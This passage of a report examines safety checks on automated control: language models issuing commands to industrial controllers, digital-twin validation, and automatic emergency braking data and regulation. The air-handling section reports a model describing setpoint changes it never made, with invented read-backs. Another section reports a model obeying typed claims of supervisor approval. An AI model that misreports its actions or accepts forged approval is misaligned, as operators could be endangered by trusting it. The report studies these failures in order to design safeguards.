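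*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts these two experiments as evidence for reinforcement learning but leaves out Google's data centres. To include them, it would require a public primary source showing that Google's controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control, in which a program forecasts the result of each option and picks the best. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, say their core algorithm is similar to the one used in the data centres. The distinction matters little for safety, because under either description forecasts by neural networks determined the commands and nobody approved each one.

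### Language models that write values to a controller

The cooling programs could choose only from a fixed set of numbers. A language model can accept any sentence, but it must work out which value the sentence refers to and what to do with that value. Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, tested how often a language model does this correctly.

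Hofmann and colleagues connected language models to a Siemens PLC through OPC UA, a communication standard that lets programs read and change named values on industrial equipment. The PLC held four values: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. Each model had one tool to read a value, one to replace it, and one to change it by an amount or a percentage, so that the model didn't have to do the arithmetic. GPT-5 Chat generated 50 commands, which the researchers reviewed. A command counted as correct only if every value it mentioned ended up right.

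| Model | Correct commands out of 50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 96% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49 | 98% |
| GPT-5 nano | 48 | 96% |
| gpt-oss:20b | 45 | 90% |
| Qwen3:32B | 45 | 90% |

The test used only 50 commands, so a model that got 48 right could have a true error rate from about 0.5% to 14%, at 95% confidence. That range is too wide to establish that the GPT-5 models are better than the other two.

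Nine errors came from using a tool incorrectly, mostly by leaving out a minus sign. When told to reduce the speed by 10 and write "Reset" in a text field, GPT-5 raised the speed by 10. Qwen3 carried out an increase of 20 twice, so the speed rose by 40. GPT-5 nano read "Drop motorspeed 5" as an instruction to set the speed to 5.

Suppose the mixer is turning at 200 rpm and the operator asks for a reduction of 50 because a worker is approaching. If the model leaves out the minus sign, it sends a command for 250 rpm. The name is on the permitted list, the value is within the range of 0 to 400, and the change is no more than 50. If the tub is full and the hatch is closed, the interlocks also allow the command, and the read-back confirms that the drive received 250. All the checks pass because they test whether the machine may run at 250 rpm without comparing that speed with the operator's request.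 A separate tool for reductions that accepts only positive numbers would prevent this error because the model would not need to include a minus sign.

The scoring was lenient in one respect, because it counted a change as correct if the model carried it out properly, even when a mistake on the previous command had left the speed wrong. On a real machine, the first mistake would remain. GPT-5's error left the motor running 20 above the intended speed, and any later relative change would have carried that difference forward.

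The scoring was strict about questions, which Hofmann and colleagues counted as errors. GPT-5 mini's only failure was asking the user to confirm its interpretation of the 48th command, which three of the other four models carried out incorrectly. One case is weak evidence, but the question was sensible, and a test that counts questions as failures will favour models that guess. A better score would distinguish between wrong actions, unnecessary questions and questions that prevented a wrong action.

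The test setup had no safety check between the model and the controller, though Hofmann and colleagues say developers could add safety levels or human approval. They then applied the method to a machine that sprays a coating onto bundles of wire from a nozzle on a robot arm. An operator could say, "Start the process, but with 20% higher speed", and the machine would do so and answer aloud. This machine used a smaller model that was not among the five tested, and it also had to turn speech into text. Hofmann and colleagues gave no accuracy figure for it. Their 96 to 98% accuracy was for typed commands on the demonstration controller.

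### The same command in two machine states

A model can translate a sentence correctly and still send a dangerous command. Taukoor and colleagues give the example "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" and note that the coating machine lacked a check. Their rule for a machine with a light curtain allows the command when the beams are clear and requires zero speed when something interrupts them.

As with their mixing tank, the text alone cannot settle the answer, and Taukoor and colleagues state the condition for any controller. Let σ(c, s) be the correct answer, allow or deny, for command *c* in machine state *s*. The text is sufficient only if, for every command and every two states,

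σ(c, s₁) = σ(c, s₂)

The light curtain breaks this condition, since the answer is "allow" in one state and "deny" in the other.

Taukoor and colleagues built 15 pairs of test cases to see what happens when models receive the missing information. Each pair combined one command with two machine states that required opposite answers, and a model scored only if it got both right. In 12 pairs, the states differed in only one value. For example, "Switch the heater on" was safe at 40°C and unsafe at 92°C. Four language models with 7 to 24 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) received the command alone, then with the machine's rules, and finally with both the rules and the current state.

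| Model | Pairs correct, text only | With rules | With rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 | 11 |

The few successes without machine state were luck, because the models gave different answers when given the same text repeatedly. With the state, the results ranged from 0 to 13, and Llama still denied 94% of the commands, which would stop most work on the machine.

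Ordinary accuracy would have hidden much of this. Of the 50 combinations of command and state in the full test, 33 were unsafe. Given only the text, Mistral Small denied every command and was right 66% of the time, while Mistral 7B allowed every command and was right 34% of the time. Neither could distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one. If the test had contained 33 safe combinations and 17 unsafe ones, the ranking would have reversed. A company choosing a model to check commands should therefore ask for its score on pairs.

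Taukoor and colleagues also swapped the two states within each pair, which reversed the correct answers. The models reversed both answers correctly in 14, 11, 4 and 1 pairs, close to their earlier scores. This suggests that the better models were responding to the values themselves, but it doesn't show whether they were reasoning about the machine or matching patterns in the text.

A short program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right, while the language model missed 2. The correct answers came from those same rules, so the result doesn't show that the program would be safe on a real machine. But it does weaken the case for using a language model to decide which commands to allow. Ordinary code can do that once an engineer has written down the rules and the controller has the current state. The language model is useful instead for turning the operator's sentence into a precise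 command.

Filters that look for harmful wording did poorly, as expected. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it also flagged 26 of 49 commands labelled harmless.

Taukoor and colleagues had Mistral 7B translate commands into controller changes and told it to refuse anything unsafe. That instruction reduced the number of out-of-range commands it translated from 30 to 7 out of 35. But it still translated all ten commands that claimed somebody had given approval. A typed statement such as "the supervisor has agreed" therefore shouldn't count as confirmation. Approval needs a separate button or login that text typed into the chat can't operate.

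The scores come from a small test. Taukoor and colleagues wrote most of the rules and took the rest from the program of a real filling station. The state values were complete, current and clearly named, but readings in a plant often aren't. Larger models may score much higher. None of the commands went to real or simulated equipment, so the experiment doesn't measure how a model behaves when it can read the machine's state directly and see the results of its commands.

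### Fourteen runs on an air-handling plant

Joo and Kim tested a language model on a working plant in South Korea that produces very dry air for a test chamber. A PLC controls the plant's commercial equipment, and several research groups work with the plant daily. The model could read the plant's measurements and send commands to change setpoints, the PLC's target values. Every command had to pass through a safety layer.

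In eight runs, the model had to raise the dew point (a measure of moisture) of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21°C. In the other six, it had to raise the chamber's temperature by 0.6°C, and a rise of 0.3 to 0.9°C counted as success. The model could change only one setpoint in each run. It received the goal but not the name of that setpoint or its limits, and had to learn both from the layer's refusals.

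The model reached the target in 12 of the 14 runs. In all eight dew point runs, the dew point entered its target band 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. In four of the six temperature runs, the temperature entered its band after about an hour. Both failures began with the chamber warmer than its natural resting temperature because other researchers had been using it. In one, the model sent no command for three hours, and the other run stopped after 41 minutes, so neither shows whether the target was within reach. Joo and Kim did not report the same tasks under a human operator or a conventional controller, so the runs show that the model could do the tasks, but not that it did them better than either.

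The safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen were for setpoints that the run did not permit: eleven for the chilled water, three for the rotor that dries the air and one for a fan. Nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The model also sent two commands for a setpoint that the plant does not allow anyone to write, and the software rejected them before they reached the layer.

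The layer refused 41% of the commands, but not all of these were necessarily dangerous. The model could find out what it was allowed to do only by trying commands, and the plant's own documentation recommends adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air. An operator who knew the plant might well have approved the chilled-water commands as good practice, although the run did not permit them. A person would therefore have been a poor replacement for the layer, which applied the limit every time.

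The limits also restricted how far the model could warm the chamber. The chamber warms by 0.15 to 0.2°C for each degree added to the supply-air setpoint, and the layer allowed a total change of 3°C. The model could therefore achieve at most about 0.5°C, which is within the accepted band but below the stated goal of 0.6°C. In one temperature run, the model kept requesting changes after it had reached the limit, and the run ended after five refusals in a row. A person answering those requests would have had to deal with five similar ones. Returning the reason for each refusal along with the remaining allowance ("0°C left today") might prevent some of these repeated requests.

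Human confirmation would have been practical on this plant. The 14 runs included 61 commands, or about four per run, and the chamber takes roughly three hours to complete most of its response to a change. An operator could take ten minutes over each request without much effect on the process. How useful the operator's approval would have been depends on the information they had, and the most worrying result of the runs concerns that information.

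### Approving on the strength of the model's own account

In at least four of the 14 runs, the model reported setpoint changes that it had not made. In one temperature run, it sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while its replies described five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. Twice it detected that the setpoint had not moved and attributed the difference to the plant.

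Joo and Kim also measured how many of the factual statements in each run were supported by the measurements and tool results available at that moment. With GLM-5.2, an open model of about 750 billion parameters used in most of the runs, 24% to 68% of the statements were unsupported. With gpt-5.6-sol, a more advanced closed model, the share was 4% to 19%. GLM-5.2 probably did worse because it often answered without reading the plant's values, while gpt-5.6-sol read them before every reply. Two language models scored the statements. One was gpt-5.6-sol itself, which could have favoured its own replies, but the two scorers agreed closely on which runs were worse.

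Four of 14 is a small sample, so the true share of such runs could be anywhere from about 8% to 58%. Even 8% would be serious if someone relied on the reports. If a model reports that it has stopped the mixer when it hasn't, a worker may walk up to blades that are still turning. The false report is more convincing if the model adds that the speed reads zero.

The same problem weakens confirmation before action. Let *e* be the share of proposed commands that are wrong, *r* the share of those wrong commands that come with a description of the right command, and *k* the share of accurately described errors that the operator catches. The share of all commands that are wrong and still get through is

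e × (r + (1 − r)(1 − k))

As a hypothetical example, suppose 4% of commands are wrong and the operator catches 90% of the errors they can see. If the descriptions are always accurate, 0.4% of commands are wrong and still get through. If half of the wrong commands come with a reassuring description, the figure rises to 2.2%, and confirmation removes less than half of the errors. This could happen if a model leaves out a minus sign when preparing a command to lower the speed. The screen may then describe a reduction while the command contains an increase.

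The remedy is to have ordinary program code, rather than the model, describe the change to the operator. The code can build the request from the command itself and a fresh reading of the drive, and display "mixer speed: now 200 rpm, after approval 250 rpm". After approval, the same code can show whether the speed has changed. Joo and Kim similarly say that the record of what happened should be the safety layer's log, not the model's account. The model can still explain why it proposes a change, but the operator should be able to tell what the change is without that explanation.

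GLM-5.2 made fewer unsupported statements when every request included current readings and the model was asked again after replying without using a tool. In two such runs, 31% to 38% of its statements still lacked support, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs without these measures.

A wrong explanation can matter too, especially before a restart. In a separate test with recorded data, Joo and Kim gave language models nine tasks, each with a tempting mistake. In one, a drying unit's own automatic control had stopped it twice outside its schedule, and the tempting mistake was to blame a fault. Across all nine tasks, models with only the names and units of the measurements avoided the tempting mistake in 60.5% of trials. Adding a written description of the plant raised this to 80.2%, but most of the improvement came in tasks whose answers were in the description.

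Information about past incidents helped only when someone gave it to the models directly. The models had to search for lessons in the plant's journal and mostly didn't read them. In one set of 80 diagnosis trials, they used the search tool in four. An operator who asks such a model why a mixer stopped may get a plausible answer that ignores an identical stop the year before, and may approve a restart because of that answer.

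### Simulating a command before sending it

Another way to check a proposed command is to try it on a computer model of the machine, often called a digital twin. Google's first cooling system similarly used forecasts of temperature and pressure to test its recommendations. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) built digital twin testing into a design for language models.

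When a measurement leaves its permitted range, one language model proposes an action. A simulation calculates the result, and a validator compares it with the limits. If the result breaks a limit, the validator reports which one, and the system uses another prompt to get a better proposal. The cycle repeats up to a set number of times. If no proposal passes, the design hands control to a cautious fallback policy or a human operator.

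Vyas and Mercangöz first tested the cycle on abstract diagrams of machine states. The task resembled finding a permitted route from "jammed" to "running" through steps such as "stopped" and "cleared". GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini always found a valid route within five retries. Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, succeeded at the first attempt in 25% of the largest diagrams and within five retries in only 30%. With an independent 25% chance on every attempt, it would have succeeded in about 82%. Retries help much less when a model keeps proposing routes that the validator has already rejected, as Llama 3.2 mostly did.

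The second test used real hardware, two small heaters in a laboratory. The model had to hold their average temperature steady while a fan cooled one of them. It took 34 seconds on average to decide, and up to 73. Meanwhile the heaters kept running on the previous command, so their temperatures no longer matched those given to the model, which caused more retries. For the later tests, Vyas and Mercangöz used a simulated plant that, unlike a real one, could pause while the model worked.

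An ordinary PID controller, which calculates its output from the size, history and rate of change of the error, did better than GPT-3.5. On the real heaters, its average error was 0.76 degrees, compared with 1.03 for GPT-3.5. On the simulated plant, its average error was 0.21, compared with 0.62. Vyas and Mercangöz conclude that the PID controller remains the better choice where speed matters and that language models suit supervision or advice. A model that takes 34 seconds to respond can't be responsible for stopping a mixer when someone approaches, because a person can walk more than 50 metres in that time. It could control the temperature of a building, which changes little in half a minute.

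Checking a proposal by simulation also requires an actual simulation, rather than the language model's own forecast. The language model forecast a temperature rise of 3.7 degrees over a period in which the correct equations gave 0.5, and in some cases it left out the heat that the heaters lose to the air. A proposal checked against such a forecast could wrongly fail or wrongly pass. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) lists the continuing need for human intervention in safety-critical conditions and the dependence on precise digital models as limits of such systems. For example, a check using a digital twin that assumes the mixer's tub is full would pass 350 rpm even when the tub is nearly empty.

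Neither of the tests by Vyas and Mercangöz exercised the most important safeguard in the design, the handover to a fallback or an operator. In the diagram test, the program kept the last route it had proposed when the retries ran out. In the heater test, it applied the best action it had found, even if that action had not passed.

The timing of the fallback also matters. Suppose the program spends 70 seconds on failed proposals and then calls an operator who has been doing something else. The plant has drifted in the meantime, and the operator needs more time to understand the situation. If the fallback takes over as soon as the first proposal fails, for example by switching the heaters to low power, the plant is already in a safe state while the program retries or the operator reads the screen. This works for a heater or a mixer, but on equipment with no safe state that a simple rule can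 reach and hold, the operator has to be involved before the retries begin.

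## Records from cars, trucks and mines

### A warning, then the brakes

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has been in everyday use for years, unlike the language models at the Korean plant, so researchers can study its effects in hundreds of thousands of crash reports.

In a car with automatic emergency braking, a camera, a radar or both monitor the road ahead. The camera usually relies on a learned model to recognise cars and people, and fixed rules determine when a collision is close enough for the system to act. A sound and a light warn the driver first. According to the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the system then applies the brakes if the driver has not braked. In many cars the driver can override the braking by pressing the accelerator hard or steering sharply.

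This is close to action with veto, but the driver has very little time to object. Dividing the stopping distance, v² / (2a), by the speed *v* gives the latest moment, in seconds before impact, at which a car with braking rate *a* can start braking and still not touch a stationary car:

t = v / (2a)

At 8 metres per second squared, *t* is about 0.9 seconds at 50 kilometres an hour and 1.7 seconds at 100, and the warning has to come earlier than that.

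A car that can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds to move 2 metres sideways, almost regardless of its forward speed. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who means to change lanes can therefore still do so safely after it is too late to brake. A system that waits for the driver to steer may brake too late to prevent a crash, while one that doesn't wait will sometimes brake when the driver was about to steer around the obstacle. False stops are therefore harder to avoid at high speed, even with a perfect camera.

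### How many crashes automatic braking prevents

The most extensive figures come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. The partnership's 2025 study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes*, combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. The non-profit MITRE did the analysis, directed by partners that include the carmakers.

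The crash reports don't show how far each car had driven. PARTS therefore counts how often other vehicles ran into a car from behind and uses that as a measure of its time in traffic, since a car's own AEB should not affect how often others hit it. Let A be the number of cars with AEB that ran into a vehicle ahead, and B the number with AEB that another vehicle hit from behind. C and D are the same counts for cars without AEB. The reduction is then

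1 − (A / B) / (C / D)

For example, if cars with AEB hit 500 vehicles and are hit by other drivers 1,000 times, while cars without AEB hit 1,000 vehicles and are hit 1,000 times, the reduction is 50%. PARTS also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

| Type of crash | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead, all crashes | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% |
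| The same, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8 to 56.8% |
| The same, serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6 to 13.2% |
| The same, serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5 to 17.8% |

The last two rows are for systems that can also detect people. PARTS suggests that AEB prevents fewer of the worst collisions between vehicles because these often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers. The reduction in all crashes with a vehicle ahead was larger for newer cars, at 51.6% for model years 2021–2023 compared with 45.5% for 2015–2017, although the study's summary gives 53% and 44%.

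These figures measure the effect of having AEB in the car, whether or not it was switched on. They also combine prevented crashes with crashes that became too mild to count in the injury category. The adjustments depend on police crash reports. PARTS includes driver distraction among its factors, but IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reported in August 2026 that US police usually fail to note phone use in them.

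The method can also make AEB look slightly more effective when false stops cause crashes. If a car brakes for no reason and the driver behind runs into it, the crash adds to B. In the example, 50 such crashes would raise B from 1,000 to 1,050 and the calculated reduction from 50% to 52.4%. PARTS says that comparisons based on miles travelled support its choice of control crashes, so the distortion is probably small. But the study can't be used to show that false stops cause few crashes.

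IIHS, which insurers fund, used a different method in *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes*, which compares crash rates for vehicles with and without the equipment, adjusting for driver characteristics and where owners keep the vehicles. It leaves out crashes in which the car was only hit from behind, because AEB would not be expected to prevent them. That is reasonable for measuring the benefit, but it would also leave out crashes in which AEB stopped a car by mistake and the vehicle behind hit it.

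According to IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance*, a warning alone reduces rear-end crashes by 27%, while a warning with automatic braking reduces them by half. In the older IIHS study, the reductions were 23% and 39%. If the cars and drivers were otherwise comparable, a system that leaves the braking to the driver provides a little over half the benefit of one that also brakes automatically.

The measured benefit depends on which crashes are counted. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports that a study by General Motors and the University of Michigan found a 57% reduction in injury crashes for the company's vehicles with AEB, close to the PARTS figure for moderate or worse injuries. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that a Highway Loss Data Institute study found only a 13% reduction in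 the rate of property damage claims. The two results are consistent because property damage claims also arise from car park scrapes and side collisions, which forward braking does little to prevent.

The results for pedestrians are harder to reconcile. IIHS found a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, about three times the PARTS figure. The vehicles and methods differed, and PARTS counted cars with ordinary AEB but no pedestrian detection as unequipped. The IIHS research also found that the effect depended on light, with reductions of about a third in daylight and on lit roads but no benefit on dark roads without lighting. An average across all conditions is therefore a poor guide to how well pedestrians are protected on unlit roads at night.

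AEB in one car also reduces the harm from sudden stops by another. Red light cameras make some drivers brake abruptly, which leads to more rear-end crashes. In *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras*, IIHS expects these crashes to become rarer as more cars have AEB. The same should apply when a car brakes for a shadow, since the car behind may brake automatically too. False stops are therefore likely to cause less harm over time, even if they remain as frequent as they are now.

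### Two records of false braking

In 2026, Hyundai recalled more than 421,000 vehicles from its 2025 and 2026 model years, mainly versions of the Tucson, because their AEB could brake unnecessarily. The company attributed this to camera software that it had tuned conservatively to detect impending crashes. It found 376 reports from an 18-month period. Four alleged that a closely following vehicle had rear-ended the Hyundai, causing four injuries in total.

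Four crashes are few compared with the number that AEB probably prevented. If 2 in every 1,000 of these vehicles would otherwise run into a vehicle ahead each year, that is about 840 crashes, and the PARTS estimate implies that AEB prevents about 410 of them. Even if Hyundai had recorded only one in 20 crashes from false stops, the true number would be 80. The rate of 2 in 1,000 is invented, but AEB would still prevent more crashes than false stops cause if the true rate were considerably lower. As with the mixer's alarms, a system can be worth having even if many of its interventions are unnecessary.

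The recall may still have been justified, because Hyundai was choosing between two versions of the software, not between automatic emergency braking and none. If the new version brakes less readily, it could miss some hazards that the old one would have caught, and the complaints would not reveal this. Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, is an extreme case of this trade-off. The company had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to avoid erratic driving, and the car killed a pedestrian. To judge an update, engineers need to run both versions on the same recordings of real hazards and harmless scenes.

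NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2022 after drivers of 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars complained that their cars slowed suddenly on highways with nothing in front of them. The cars were using cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, and the agency found that the events did not involve automatic emergency braking. The complaints therefore shouldn't count against emergency braking, although drivers may call both this slowing and false emergency braking "phantom braking".

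Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the inquiry in July 2026. The agency had 300 reports when it opened the inquiry. New reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA found that the cars had stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the following vehicle had not shrunk enough to cause a collision.

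A short calculation shows why the size of the speed loss matters so much. If the driver behind brakes just as hard but *τ* seconds later, and the car in front loses speed Δv, the gap between them shrinks by

Δv × τ

Drivers in the Tesla complaints described losing 10 to 20 miles an hour. If a Tesla loses 15 miles an hour, or 6.7 metres a second, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap between them shrinks by 10 metres. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers that distance in a third of a second, so only someone following dangerously closely would hit the Tesla. If the Tesla instead stopped completely from that speed, the gap would shrink by 45 metres, and anyone less than 1.5 seconds behind would hit it.

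### Trucks that stop for shadows

Some trucks in a US inquiry stopped completely. *NHTSA*, a Land Line article on the agency's braking rules, cites 18 complaints that Freightliner trucks braked "without an actual roadway obstacle". NHTSA opened its inquiry in 2023 and was still investigating in late 2026. Land Line belongs to the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which opposes requiring AEB on trucks, so it may not have chosen its cases neutrally.

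Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* gives much larger numbers for the same inquiry. According to the article, the agency had reviewed hundreds of reports on Freightliner and Western Star trucks, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. The smaller count may include only complaints that drivers sent to the agency, while the larger may include the manufacturer's records. Neither count shows how many of the crashes false braking caused.

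False braking can also endanger a truck when nothing is following it. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes how driver Carrie Moore's truck braked falsely on a snowy Michigan highway, jackknifed and nearly hit the median. A vehicle that bends in the middle can lose control under braking that a car could handle. Liquid moving about in a tanker also changes how the driver has to stop it. A braking rule set for a dry road and a fixed load could be wrong for the same truck when the road or load changes.

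A truck can make a false stop even when it recognizes objects correctly. In 2026, Paccar recalled more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks from model year 2027 because their radar software failed to save a setting and went back to a default value that placed the radar further left on the truck than it was. The trucks could therefore treat a stationary or slow object in the left lane as relevant and brake for it.

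The radar may have measured such an object correctly, but the program combined that measurement with a wrong stored value for the radar's position on the truck. More training pictures for a learned model would not have helped. A simple check at every start could compare the stored position with the correct value for that truck and, if they differ, switch off automatic braking and warn the driver. Range checks on the brake command would not catch the fault, because hard braking is within the permitted range.

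Paccar estimated that 0.1% of the recalled trucks, about six vehicles, had the defect. But by 4 November it had received eight warranty claims and eight reports, none involving an injury. The same truck may account for several of these, or the estimate may be too low.

Despite these cases, the evidence favours warnings and automatic braking in trucks. Heavy Duty Trucking describes an IIHS study of about 2,000 crashes over more than 2 billion miles between 2017 and 2019. Trucks with forward collision warning had 44% fewer rear-end crashes, and trucks with automatic emergency braking had 41% fewer. Because the study includes miles driven, it doesn't have to estimate time in traffic from how often trucks were hit from behind.

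In trucks, automatic braking did not reduce crashes more than warnings did, unlike in cars. This may be because professional drivers respond to warnings more reliably. Differences between the fleets could also hide a benefit, and automatic braking may make crashes milder without preventing them. Fleet owners therefore can't assume that automatic braking will benefit trucks as much as cars.

The drivers' association and the regulators disagree about how much control drivers should have over automatic emergency braking (AEB). A 2023 proposal from NHTSA and the federal trucking agency would require heavy trucks to have AEB and keep it on while operating. In their comments, drivers described false stops caused by overpass shadows or by guardrails on curves. If such a stop recurs at the same bridge every day, a driver who can't switch the system off can only brace for it or take another road.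 The agencies have not issued a final rule.

### What a count of complaints leaves out

The number of reports about false stops depends on how often they happen per mile, how many miles the vehicles travel and what share of events anyone reports:

N = λ × M × r

Usually only the number of reports is public, not the share of false stops that drivers report. If Hyundai's 376 reports came from a tenth of all events, there were 3,760 false stops. If they came from one in a thousand, there were 376,000, or nearly one per vehicle. A driver has little reason to report a brief slowdown on an empty road, but probably has a reason to report a damaged bumper. These reports therefore overstate the share of false stops that end in a crash and understate the number of both false stops and crashes.

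Publicity changes *r*. Complaints about Tesla's cars rose after the company stopped using radar in 2021 and relied on cameras alone, but they also rose after news of a recall for phantom braking. We can't tell from the count how much of the rise came from worse sensing and how much from greater awareness. The later fall is also hard to explain. Tesla's software updates in early 2022 may explain an early drop, but reports kept falling from 2024 to 2026. Further software changes could have reduced phantom braking, or owners might have got used to it, used the functions less, or stopped complaining.

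Investigators can estimate how many events are missing from two separate lists by counting how many appear on both. Suppose each list contains 8 false stops, and 4 of them appear on both. The second list contains half of the events on the first, so it probably contains about half of all events, and the total is about 8 × 8 / 4 = 16. Together the lists contain 12 different events, so about 4 are missing from both. This method works only if being on one list does not make an event more likely to be on the other. A driver who complains to the maker will often visit the dealer as well, so the true total is usually higher than this estimate.

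The vehicles could supply much better data. If each one recorded every automatic braking event, the speed lost and whether the driver pressed the accelerator in response, the maker would know both λ and M without depending on complaints. Drivers also override correct braking, so an accelerator press doesn't prove that a stop was false. But a reviewer could check a sample of the camera recordings and correct the count, as engineers do with vibration alarms on industrial machines.

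Hyundai and Paccar each identified a cause in their recalls, so there is little doubt that false braking occurred, though nobody knows how often. The agency ended the Tesla inquiry because it judged the demonstrated hazard to be low, which does not show that the slowing had stopped.

### FMVSS 127 and the proposed delay

US law currently lets carmakers decide how well their automatic emergency braking (AEB) works. FMVSS 127, a federal safety standard that NHTSA adopted in May 2024, would change this for cars and other vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, vehicles must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles an hour and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must also engage automatically at up to 90 miles an hour for a vehicle and up to 45 for a pedestrian. The standard also requires a warning,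 and the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) specifies its visual and audio signals.

With braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 48 metres to stop from 62 miles an hour. It has to identify a stationary vehicle from farther away than that, including at night. From 90 miles an hour it would need about 101 metres, but at that speed the standard only requires the brakes to engage, even if the car still crashes.

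The standard also includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a strongly radar-reflecting steel plate of the kind that covers roadwork trenches. In the other, it passes between two parked vehicles. The car travels at 80 kilometres an hour in both, and its automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration, or about 2.5 metres per second squared. A car that decelerated at 2 metres per second squared for two seconds would pass, although it would lose 14 kilometres an hour.

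These tests cover two known causes of false stops, the plate and the parked cars, at one speed. They don't cover bridge shadows or guardrails in curves, and they can't measure how often a car brakes falsely in ordinary driving. A maker could also tune its software to recognise the plate and the parked cars without improving anything else. The standard therefore specifies how a car must respond to a hazard much more precisely than how often it may brake without one.

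On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking (AEB) deadline for large carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small-volume makers from 2030 to 2032. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless the agency completes the change, although FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* and Land Line described the extension as decided. The proposal also includes procedures for checking that AEB can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver.

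NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". CollisionWeek reported that current systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light in preliminary tests of 2025 models. According to the notice quoted by Land Line, US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so any model that can't meet the standard by the deadline would be barred from sale.

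The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025 to block the standard, and the case is on hold. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French, says that the group considers the 62-mile-an-hour requirement unrealistic and expects the current standard to make cars behave erratically. The steering calculation partly supports this objection, because a car has to brake earlier at high speed than many drivers would. The objection doesn't apply to the requirement to detect pedestrians in the dark, where the main problem is cars failing to stop.

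Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unjustified and dangerous, and says it would allow thousands of avoidable crashes, according to *Сотни жизней под угрозой* (110km.ru, 2026), an article on a Russian car site. The group also calls the government inconsistent for promoting driverless cars, which depend on similar braking technology, while considering that technology too immature for family cars. IIHS (2024) had already called the original 2029 deadline unnecessarily distant.

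The argument about driverless cars is weaker than it sounds, because a company that runs a small fleet can use expensive sensors and restrict the cars to mapped roads, while an ordinary car must work wherever its owner drives. The estimate of lost safety is more persuasive. NHTSA projected that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. If that is right, a two-year delay would lead to about 720 more deaths, or fewer if makers improved their automatic emergency braking before they had to. The delay could also prevent some crashes if rushed designs would have braked when there was no hazard.

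Nobody has good figures for that last effect. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* says the agency is inviting data and comments, and suggests that the agency could reconsider if there is evidence of serious risks from unexpected braking. Center for Auto Safety's *The Auto Industry Fights Against Safety* supports the standard but also lists Nissan, Volkswagen, Tesla and Honda models whose owners have reported unwanted stops.

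### Speed assistance in European cars

A timely command to slow down can prevent an injury that a stop command would come too late to prevent. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared stops from 50 kilometres an hour in about 12 metres. If it starts braking at the same point from 60 kilometres an hour, it is still moving at about 33 kilometres an hour after those 12 metres.

The European Union has required intelligent speed assistance in new types of car since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule, But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023) describes the technology as prompting drivers to brake when they exceed the local limit. A camera reads speed limit signs, usually with a learned model, and many cars also look up the limit on a digital map. The car may respond with a sound, a vibration or pressure against the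 driver's foot on the accelerator, all of which only recommend slowing down.

The rules also allow a design that automatically reduces engine power. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator a little harder, without looking for a switch. This override suits a mild command because it takes a fraction of a second and cancels only the current intervention. Drivers can also turn speed assistance off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

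A system can read a sign correctly and still get the speed limit wrong. A camera may read the sign for an exit lane, a limit that applies only in rain or at certain hours, or a sticker on the back of a lorry. A map may be out of date or lack the limit at new roadworks. If a system gets 2% of signs wrong and the car passes 50 signs an hour, the driver receives about one wrong limit an hour.

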